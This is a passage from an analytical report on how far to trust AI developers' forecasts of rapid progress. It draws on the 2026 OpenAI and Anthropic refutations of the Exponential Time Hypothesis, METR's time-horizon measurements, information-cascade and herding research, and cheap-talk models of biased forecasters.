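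Spiro found no sign that people had adopted the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out, human forecasts did move towards the models' answers, but that could be because people moved towards the truth as news came in. The test was weak because it had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and because it compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after January 2023, when hardly anyone had had time to form the habit of asking a chatbot. The three models are also old, and newer ones might resemble each other more or less than these do.

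Some analysts already ask AI models for much more than a probability. GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus wrote most of the first draft of the RAND report, while the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The report discusses forecasts by AI company leaders, among others, so models from three developers helped write an assessment of developers' predictions.

### What only the developers can see

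A developer sees what a new model can do before anyone else, and may never release it. In October 2026, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Reading Messy Proofs*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that Claude was perhaps not as good at proving theorems as OpenAI's "unreleased" model. Outsiders could read that model's proofs but could not try the model.

Private evidence of this kind makes a developer's statements more informative, because listeners can't get the information anywhere else and because one company's internal mistakes needn't affect another's. If OpenAI and Anthropic each see large gains in separate unreleased models, a faulty test at OpenAI wouldn't explain the gains at Anthropic. Sarma and colleagues concluded that developers are best placed to track how far AI is speeding up AI research, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less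 reliable.

The company also chooses what to disclose. Suppose it runs ten independent tests on a new model, and each shows a large gain with probability 0.8 if progress is fast and 0.3 if it is slow. If the company reported one test at random, news of a large gain would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 divided by 0.3, or about 2.7. If it can pick which test to report, it will almost always have a large gain to announce, because at least one of the ten tests will show one 97% of the time even if progress is slow. The ratio then falls to about 1.03, so even a true announcement would provide almost no evidence of fast progress.

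A listener who knew how many tests the developer had run, and how the others came out, could correct for this. Otherwise, a true statement about a private result may deserve little more weight than a chief executive's general optimism.

### Two refutations in one week

A listener needs to trust developers far more when they agree on a prediction than when they agree on a result. If two leaders predict fast progress, the listener has to consider their motives and sources, but anyone with the skill can check two companies' proofs of the same theorem.

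In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a 1999 conjecture about the 3-SAT problem. The problem is to decide whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under ETH, even the best algorithm would need at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. Both companies' systems found algorithms whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. In OpenAI's version, as Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent grows no faster than a multiple of *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*.

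The dates give a fair idea of what each company could have known about the other's work.

| Date in October 2026 | Event | Who could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | OpenAI releases hundreds of mathematical manuscripts | everyone |
| 16 October | an internal Claude model finds the core algorithm, by Anthropic's account | Anthropic |
| 25 October | date on OpenAI's ETH paper | OpenAI |
| 26 October | OpenAI announces its refutation | everyone |
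| 27 October, 05:12 UTC | Anthropic posts its own paper | everyone |

The provenance statement in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes the two discoveries as independent and concurrent. If the date of 16 October is right, Anthropic's model had the core algorithm ten days before OpenAI announced anything about ETH. OpenAI can't have worked from Anthropic's paper either, since OpenAI's announcement came first. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the 16 October date, and the date on OpenAI's file shows only when the paper was ready, which may have been long after the model found the proof.

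Anthropic's statement mentions the rival announcement, so Anthropic had seen it before publishing. The interval was about a day at most. Human mathematicians would have struggled to rework and machine-check a rival's proof that quickly, but the short interval is weaker evidence against copying when AI systems can do much of the work.

Anthropic also knew by then roughly what OpenAI's system could do. Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the release of 6 October contained 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems, many of them in theoretical computer science. The release gave any rival good reason to try its best model on famous conjectures, and OpenAI's success may well have influenced which problems Anthropic attempted and when. The two models also drew on the same published mathematics. Anthropic's paper has 92 references, including work from a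 2026 conference.

None of this affects whether the theorem is true. Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language whose small checking program verifies every step. A reader who runs the check needn't care who wrote the proof, what they hoped to gain or whether they copied it. Ordinary proofs require more trust. Fortnow, who assumes a new proof is wrong until convinced otherwise, admitted in *Reading Messy Proofs* that he had given up on fully understanding several celebrated results and relied on their authors and other readers. Anthropic's proof is valid even though the site that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

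The program can't check whether the formal statement means what the company says it means. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, compared the formal statement with the intended result for OpenAI's proof and found that the Lean version expresses it correctly, with a slightly weaker bound. Szeider also worked out that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could hold an input that large, so the algorithm won't solve 3-SAT problems any faster in practice, although the theorem is important.

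Once the first proof had passed the check, the second added nothing to the case against ETH. It did add to the case that AI is improving, because it showed that systems from two companies, not just one exceptional model, could do mathematics at this level. Outsiders still have to trust the developers on some points. They can't tell from a valid proof whether a model found it "with no human input", as Anthropic reports, or from a list of successes how often a model fails. The failure rate matters for judging the model, though not the theorems, and Fortnow noted that the AI behind the 6 October release had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received.

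### How METR measures the trend

Few claims about AI come with a proof, so outsiders mostly have to measure. METR's method, which it sets out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task, looks for cases where the model cheated, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a model with horizon *h* completes a task that takes a person time *t* is:

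P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The number *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so they resemble what a new contractor might receive more than the work of someone who knows the project well. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person does in two hours, and it doesn't measure how long the model itself works. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

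In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or grown nearly sevenfold a year, and warned that it had few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR then added much longer tasks, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly. Some of them were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

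The same update warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is the expert time required, since having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. Another is that much important work has no automatic test of success. METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its own staff grade the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff found none useful. The models had still improved at this task, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

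A pseudonymous outside analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), also checked METR's calculations in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Plausible errors could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but they changed the doubling time by less than 10%, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how fast the horizons double. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people.

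Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid early growth was therefore easier to achieve than it looked on the graph, but this doesn't account for recent growth, since today's horizons are far beyond 30 minutes.

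Other measurements point in the same direction. On a separate machine-learning benchmark, *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of 4.8 months up to February 2026, although an AI model had estimated how long the tasks would take people. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics, which it noted were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, where a computer can mark the answers and so provide a training signal. The measurements could therefore share a bias, being right about tasks with checkable answers but overstating how fast AI is improving at everything else.

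Some of the best evidence of such a gap comes from the developers' own private data. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data that OpenAI and Google published about internal use with estimates extrapolated from METR's graph. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, which matters more for a claim about the trend. People disagree about how to interpret the gap, since real assignments are messier than test tasks. Still, the numbers are more believable because the two companies had little commercial reason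 to publish such unflattering results.

### What evaluators need from developers

METR can test a public model without much help, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one. It publishes time horizons only for public models, so its graph always lags behind what the companies have seen internally. Even with access to a model, METR may have to rely partly on the developer's word. When it evaluated GPT-5 before release, OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the measured results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

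For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access to internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research. In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what they published. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It could also publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

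Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. This is stronger evidence than a statement from Anthropic alone, because METR saw the underlying material and could have reached a different conclusion. In Goldman's terms, METR was a follower who checks. But even those who saw the material found it ambiguous, and readers can't examine it.

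What Anthropic redacted can't influence forecasts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind as long as those companies can't see it, so similar internal findings there would be close to separate evidence. But the published conclusions can influence anyone's forecasts. Mowshowitz wrote within days that the report had moved many people towards shorter timelines, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, described a "strong update" in the same direction. Someone who heard several forecasters shorten their timelines that month might have counted each as new evidence, even though they had all read the same report about one company.

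### Critics who accept the trend

Some of the developers' critics also expect AI to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study what limits AI's effects. They call advanced AI transformative, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its impact more than a lack of capability will. For example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless institutions find better ways to test drugs. They say AI chief executives who predict a century's progress within a few years overlook such bottlenecks.

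They also dispute how widely the gains extend and see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They take the possibility that AI will automate AI research seriously and plan to repeat the experiment regularly with better models.

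Their agreement with the developers about rapid capability gains is stronger evidence than another chief executive's would be, because they have no frontier model to sell and openly reject much of what the developers say about the consequences. It is only partly independent, since they too judge progress partly from public benchmarks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but don't accept that this will transform society on the developers' schedule, so they endorse a narrower claim than most of the developers' predictions.

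## Do competing forecasters copy one another?

Besides sharing evidence, developers hear one another's forecasts and might herd, which means moving their stated views closer to what others have said than their own evidence supports. Economists have studied herding since the early 1990s, mostly among investors and stock analysts. They have found equally good reasons for forecasters to copy their rivals and to exaggerate disagreements with them.

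### How a cascade starts

People can copy one another even when each of them reasons correctly. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagined 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is better. Ninety-nine of them have private evidence for B, but the one person with evidence for A chooses first and picks A. The second person's evidence for B cancels out the first person's evidence for A, so the second person falls back on the initial 51% and also picks A. The third person can tell that the second would have picked A whatever their private evidence, so learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision. All 100 end up in A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better.

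Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this process an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An example with AI developers shows how little evidence can start a cascade. Suppose the developers' leaders announce in turn whether progress will be fast or slow, and the two are equally likely beforehand. Each leader has private evidence that is right two times in three and hears all the earlier announcements. When the evidence is tied, leaders follow their own private evidence.

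The first leader reports what their own evidence suggests. The second does the same, because at worst their evidence conflicts with the first leader's and the two are tied. If both say "fast" and the third leader's evidence points to slow progress, the third leader can work out that two pieces of evidence favour fast progress and only one favours slow, so it is sensible to announce "fast". The third leader would have said "fast" whatever their own evidence was, so the fourth leader learns nothing from that announcement and faces the same choice. A cascade has started, and everyone who speaks later will also say "fast".

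If the first two leaders disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third is in the same position as the first. A cascade begins as soon as one side leads by two. When the sides are level, the next two leaders are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and split with probability 4/9. Because both being right is four times as likely as both being wrong, a cascade is wrong one time in five, however many people join later. The chance that ten leaders speak without starting a cascade is (4/9)⁵, or less than 2%.

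| Unanimous speakers | Odds in favour if all report their own evidence | Odds in favour in a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

The group does better if its members are a little stubborn. Bikhchandani and his co-authors originally assumed that a person facing a tie would toss a coin. By their formula, a cascade would then be wrong two times in seven, because the second speaker's agreement might be only a coin toss. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), describes a model in which overconfident entrepreneurs improve everyone else's decisions by sticking to their own information. Founders of AI companies may well help others in the same way.

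A slightly better-informed first speaker can make the group less accurate. If everyone knows that the first speaker is right 68% of the time instead of 67%, a second speaker with contrary evidence should defer, and so should all the others. The group then relies on one person's evidence and is wrong 32% of the time instead of 20%. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin avoided this problem by voting in reverse order of seniority.

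### Why a cascade about AI might not last

Cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. In the example, even the hundredth leader to say "fast" knows that the evidence favors it by a margin of only two pieces. If a new public result of the same quality points the other way, the margin falls to one, and the next leader with contrary evidence will say "slow". New public results about AI appear all the time, including METR's time horizons and other benchmark scores, so a mistaken cascade about the trend would probably not last long unless those measurements were wrong in the same way.

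The model also assumes that people see what others concluded but not why. This assumption fits AI only partly, because developers publish some of their evidence and withhold the rest. If people in the model could also see each other's evidence, it would keep accumulating and the group would eventually settle on the right answer.

The model also allows only two answers. As Bikhchandani and colleagues explain, cascades usually don't form when people can choose any point on a continuous scale, because even a small private doubt shifts the answer slightly and others can see the shift. A chief executive with doubts can move a forecast from 2028 to 2029, but someone who says only that progress "is not slowing down" reveals much less. So a cascade could more easily produce agreement about the trend than about dates, and the leaders do agree closely only about the trend.

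### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). In the basic version, students earned money for correctly guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each student privately saw one ball from the urn, then announced a guess to the others. The ball pointed to the right answer two times in three. Across all versions of the experiment, cascades formed in 87 of the 122 rounds in which they were possible, or 71%.

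Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, doubted that people reason as the theory assumes. In their experiment, the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than correct probabilistic reasoning did. That would make real cascades rarer than the model predicts, and each additional opinion more informative. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the original experiment and added a version that rewarded people for conforming, which produced substantial cascades. The 2021 survey cites an experiment in which some professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices instead of their own information.

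### Being wrong in company

Unlike the diners and the students, who cared only about being right, professional forecasters also care about looking competent, which gives them a separate reason to copy. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), Scharfstein and Stein argued that managers may ignore what they privately know and imitate other managers' investments to protect their reputations.

Their argument depends on how observers judge a mistake. Suppose half of all forecasters are skilled and right 80% of the time, while the rest are guessing, and nobody knows who is who. The skilled ones all read the evidence in the same way, so they are right or wrong together. Two forecasters speak, and listeners later compare both forecasts with what happened. If listeners take the forecasts at face value, this is how likely they should think it that the second forecaster is skilled:

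| | The first forecaster was right | The first forecaster was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The second forecaster was right | 65% | 53% |
| The second forecaster was wrong | 13% | 46% |

A forecaster who is wrong along with the other loses little reputation, since the 46% is close to the starting 50%. Being wrong alone is far more damaging because two skilled forecasters would never disagree. At least one of them must have been guessing, and the forecaster who was wrong is more likely to be the one who guessed.

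Suppose the second forecaster's private evidence contradicts what the first one said, which leaves the outcome at 50–50. The second forecaster will have an average reputation of 33% after dissenting and 56% after agreeing. The figure for agreeing falls to 50% if listeners realise that the second forecaster would have agreed anyway, but that is still better than dissenting.

Skilled people make the same mistakes in this example, but herding usually doesn't require that. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed this in a comment published under the same title as Scharfstein and Stein's paper, which had treated shared mistakes as necessary. Suppose skilled forecasters make their mistakes independently, but everyone starts out thinking that fast progress is 55% likely. The first forecaster says "fast" and the second has evidence for "slow". These cancel out, leaving fast progress 55% likely, so the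 second forecaster also says "fast" because that is the better bet for looking right. A manager who cares only about reputation would make the same 55% bet with an investor's money, even if the investor might refuse it because they could lose much more than they could gain.

### Standing out from the crowd

Forecasters also gain from being noticed, and repeating a rival's number attracts little attention. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled economists who share the same information and beliefs. Some of their customers follow forecasters closely and value accuracy, while occasional customers go to whoever did best last time. In the model, the economists publish a range of forecasts that matches the true range of possible outcomes.

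Suppose, for example, that ten forecasters all believe a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in 2028, a 30% chance in 2029 and a 10% chance in 2030. Those who name the right year share the publicity equally. If all ten say 2028, each can expect 6% of the publicity, and the first to switch to 2029 can expect 30%. Forecasters keep switching until six say 2028, three say 2029 and one says 2030. Each can then expect 10%, and nobody gains by moving. An outsider would think the forecasters disagreed, even though all ten believe the same probabilities.

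An earlier version of the paper found support for the model in twenty years of US economic output forecasts collected by the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster's, yet many forecasters regularly departed from it by a wide margin. The model predicts that forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity will depart furthest from the average. The heads of AI companies attract a great deal of publicity, which is another reason not to treat differences between the dates they forecast as a sign of independence.

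Ottaviani and Sørensen analysed both forces in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006). If a forecaster wants to appear well informed and the audience expects honesty, the forecast will lean towards what everyone already believed. If forecasters compete in a contest that only the most accurate can win, they will exaggerate their differences. Which force is stronger in practice depends on what forecasters are rewarded for.

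### What stock analysts do

Stock analysts are a good group to study because they publish thousands of forecasts of company earnings and the real figures arrive within months. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found, in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. Among equally accurate analysts, the inexperienced ones were also more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts therefore had a reputational reason to stay close to the consensus.

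Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had more experience, a better record or a larger employer, and that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones.

Analysts with the same information should make similar forecasts, so an analyst whose forecast is close to the consensus may not have copied it. *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) presents a test that allows for this by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Suppose the consensus is that a company will earn $1.00 a share and an analyst privately expects $1.10. If the analyst publishes $1.10, actual earnings should fall below the forecast about half the time. A herding analyst would publish a figure closer to the consensus, such as $1.05, and earnings would fall below that less than half the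 time. If the analyst exaggerated and published $1.20, earnings would fall below the forecast more than half the time.

The test combines this overshooting rate with the matching undershooting rate for forecasts below the consensus. A recession that reduced everyone's earnings would push one rate up and the other down, so it wouldn't look like exaggeration. Bernhardt and his co-authors found that analysts exaggerated, overshooting the consensus in the direction of their private information, which economists call anti-herding. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann applied the same test to forecasts of how many houses builders would start, and also found anti-herding.

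The first two findings are compatible with Bernhardt's because the tests made different comparisons. Hong and Clement, with their co-authors, compared analysts with one another, whereas Bernhardt's test compared their forecasts with actual outcomes. Newcomers could stay closer to the consensus than veterans do while analysts as a whole still exaggerate their differences from it. *Do financial analysts herd?* does conflict with Bernhardt's result. It used a newer test, based on whether forecasts bunch together or spread out as more analysts cover a company, and found strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to herd.

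Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts on average give too much weight to their private information, and more so when their forecast is more favourable than the consensus. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found a possible reason. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus made better career moves, and during the stock market mania of the period, optimism mattered more and accuracy less. Forecasters can therefore share a bias towards good news even if they don't copy one another.

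Investors seem to allow for some of this copying. Emory Business' *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011) summarises research by Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Woojin Kim on stock recommendations for 5,714 firms between 1993 and 2005. Share prices responded much more to recommendations that moved away from the consensus than to ones that moved towards it. People judging AI forecasts could sensibly give more weight to an industry leader who moves away from the industry consensus than to one who moves towards it.

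### What happens when people see each other's estimates

Unlike surveys of analysts, experiments can show what the same people would have said in isolation. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions about subjects such as Swiss geography and crime. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw nothing, while others saw the average answer or everybody's answers. Among those who saw other people's answers, the answers became more similar and the students became more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate.

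Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) that seeing other people's answers made the group average more accurate if everyone had equal influence, because the least accurate people tended to revise the most. This challenged the view that social influence makes crowds less accurate. But if one central person had much more influence, the group tended to follow that person, whether they were right or wrong. Public discussion of AI looks more like this second case, because a handful of famous executives dominate it.

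In a field experiment for *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Zhi Da and Xing Huang worked with Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast company earnings, and randomly varied whether forecasters could see others' forecasts. People who saw other forecasts made better ones, but they used less of their private information, so the group's average forecast got worse. Estimize later began hiding other people's forecasts from users until they had made their own.

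An AI executive who listens carefully to rivals may be like Dawn in Barnett's logic exam, whose answers are reliable but add no new evidence for anyone who has already heard the others.

### What copying would look like among AI developers

Each of these theories makes different predictions about AI developers, and so does the simpler explanation that they react to the same evidence.

| Explanation | Who moves first | What rivals do next | Forecast dates | Newcomers |
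|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | anyone; early speakers matter most | repeat the claim without new evidence, but switch easily on public news | can differ even if everyone agrees on the trend | follow, unless others think them better informed |
| Protecting a reputation | someone whose reputation is secure | move towards the leader | cluster | stay close to the consensus |
| Seeking publicity | someone who needs attention | choose a different date | spread out | bolder |
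| Shared evidence | anyone, after a public result | all move at about the same time | cluster if the evidence is clear | no different |

Hassabis's and Amodei's forecasts give some evidence against simple copying. Hassabis lengthened his AGI forecast to five to ten years in March 2025, while Amodei was still saying two or three. A forecaster who felt safer agreeing with others would be unlikely to do that. But a wish for publicity or Hassabis's stricter definition of AGI could also explain the gap.

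The timing of forecasts is harder to interpret. When several leaders grew more confident in January 2025, they had heard one another, but they had also all just seen OpenAI's o3 results. Separating copying from shared evidence would require a case in which one leader changed a forecast without an important new result and rivals soon followed. The order is at least known for the September 2026 call for a slowdown, which Amodei made before others endorsed it.

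Forecasts across a whole field can shift quickly even when forecasters have no fear of being the only one to hold a view. Sarma and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023 the median date AI researchers gave for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. An individual answer to a large survey brings neither fame nor embarrassment, so reputation and publicity can't explain much of that shift. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the researchers were probably reacting to the same new systems, to what people were saying about those systems, or to both.

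Whether newcomers are bolder is a poor test of copying in this industry, because the founder of a new AI company may be rich, famous and in control of the board, while a junior analyst can lose a job over one strange forecast. Being behind might matter more than being new. Yin and Zhang treated analysts from 1991 to 2007 as competitors in a tournament and found that those losing partway through became bolder than those winning. The losing analysts' changes in boldness were also less informative. By analogy, a dramatic forecast from a developer that has fallen behind deserves less weight than the same forecast from the leader.

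Bernhardt's test would be the most direct, but it needs forecasts whose outcomes are known. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of these among the field's main weaknesses, and a forecast of AGI by 2030 can't be scored in 2026. The test could use forecasts of next year's benchmark scores or time horizons if enough developers published them.

Developers could also do what Estimize did. If each wrote down a forecast of the trend for the coming year before seeing anyone else's, and all published on the same day, nobody could copy that year's numbers. Any agreement among the forecasts would then have to come from something else, such as shared evidence, what the developers had already heard from one another, or a shared interest in optimism.

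## What do developers gain by predicting fast progress, and does rivalry correct it?

Even developers who couldn't copy one another would all profit from the same answer.

The clearest benefit developers get from predicting fast progress is capital. A developer has to pay for chips and data centres long before its models earn anything, so its investors rely largely on forecasts. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round at a valuation close to $1 trillion, and Fortune (2026) called the demand relentless. By October the company had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, about six times its cash on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). It can meet those commitments only if revenue keeps growing very quickly or investors keep expecting it to.

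Forecasts may also attract recruits. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight". That summer, Meta was offering researchers at rival companies very large pay packages to join its new superintelligence lab. The pay probably mattered more than the prediction, although staff who hold shares gain if predictions raise the share price.

Short timelines also attract political attention. In January 2025 Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the United States should keep advanced chips from China, partly because AI smarter than almost all humans was likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. The case would have been less urgent if he had expected such AI in 2050. Export controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

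The evidence that developers gain from predicting fast progress is weakest for customers. A business may prefer a supplier it expects to be ahead next year, but it can also try the product. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 despite its leaders' optimism about the future, and Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown partly to users disliking several of its models.

A leader whose forecast proves wrong loses some credibility, but usually not for years. A forecast of AGI within three years can help raise money for three years before it fails, and by then the leader may have revised it or adopted a looser definition of AGI. A developer that acts on its forecast risks much more. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some of Anthropic's agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand, and that missing certain obligations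 could trigger defaults elsewhere. A company that privately expected AI to stall would be reckless to sign such agreements, so they are better evidence of sincerity than any essay, though they don't show that the company is right.

### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose several developers each forecast the same quantity. Developer *i*'s forecast can be written as:

*x*ᵢ = *T* + *b* + *e*ᵢ

Here *T* is the truth, *b* is the common bias, an error in the same direction that all the developers share, and *e*ᵢ is developer *i*'s individual error. The average of *n* forecasts is then:

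*T* + *b* + (*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ) / *n*

As *n* grows, only the last term shrinks.

Suppose AI time horizons will take eight months to double, and five developers predict 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 months. Their average is 5, which is three months too short. A hundred developers with the same bias would also average about 5, but a careless listener would trust that average more.

A listener who knew that the bias was three months could correct for it, and the five forecasts would be excellent evidence. Usually a listener can guess the direction of the bias from the speakers' interests, but not its size. To estimate the size, the listener needs past forecasts with known outcomes, or forecasts from people who don't share the motive.

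Subtracting one forecast from another also removes the common bias. If a leader always exaggerates by the same amount, a change in that leader's forecast is still informative even though the forecast is wrong. This works only if the bias stays constant, and a company about to sell shares has more reason to exaggerate than it had a year earlier.

### What a listener can learn from cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it at the time. Most forecasts of AGI fit this definition. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a speaker knows the truth but wants the listener to believe something slightly different, the listener can learn less from cheap talk the further apart their interests are.

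Suppose the pace of AI progress could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A developer knows the pace and wants investors to think it is 10 points faster than it is. If investors believed its exact numbers, the developer would announce 60 when the truth was 50. Investors would learn to subtract 10, the developer would start announcing 70, and soon investors could learn nothing from the numbers.

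Vaguer statements can still be believable. In this example the developer can credibly report whether the pace is "slow" (below 30) or "fast" (above 30). Investors who hear "slow" will estimate 15, and those who hear "fast" will estimate 65. If the true pace is 20, the developer would like investors to believe 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so the developer says "slow". If the true pace is 40, it would like them to believe 50, which is closer to 65, so it says "fast". A developer that wanted to exaggerate less could credibly use more categories.

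| How much faster the developer wants progress to seem | Most categories it can credibly use |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1, so listeners learn nothing |

The developer in this example wants to exaggerate by a fixed amount. A developer that wanted investors to expect the fastest possible progress, whatever the truth, would always say "fast", so investors would learn nothing from its statements. Real developers are probably somewhere between these two, since they will need investors' trust again in a few years.

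*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) describes a listener who hears from two experts in turn. Consulting both experts always helped the listener when they were biased in opposite directions, but never when they were biased in the same direction. If developers all want investors to expect fast progress, they resemble the experts who share a bias.

### When rivalry brings out the truth

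A more hopeful result applies to statements that listeners can check. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, assumed that speakers can withhold facts but can't lie about the ones they disclose. A sceptical buyer facing a single seller should then assume that anything missing is bad news. Sellers with good news will disclose it. Buyers then think worse of sellers who stay silent, so those with mediocre news disclose it too, and this continues until almost everything is disclosed.

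This reasoning works only if buyers know what a seller might be hiding, and outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run on an unreleased model. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can protect less sophisticated listeners. A listener will learn the truth if, for every mistake they might make, at least one informed party would gain by correcting it. Courts rely on something similar when they hear from both the prosecution and the defence.

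Whether this works for AI depends on the claim. Imagine five developers, each worth $100 billion. One falsely claims to have the best model, and investors move $10 billion to it from each of the others. Every rival then has a $10 billion reason to expose the claim. Suppose the developer instead exaggerates how fast AI in general will improve, and all five companies gain $10 billion in value. Every rival would then lose that gain by objecting.

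Rivalry should therefore correct claims about who is ahead much better than claims about the whole industry. In the equation above, it reduces the individual errors but leaves the common bias, which is the error that matters most. Averaging has the same effect, so even an average of fierce competitors' forecasts keeps that bias.

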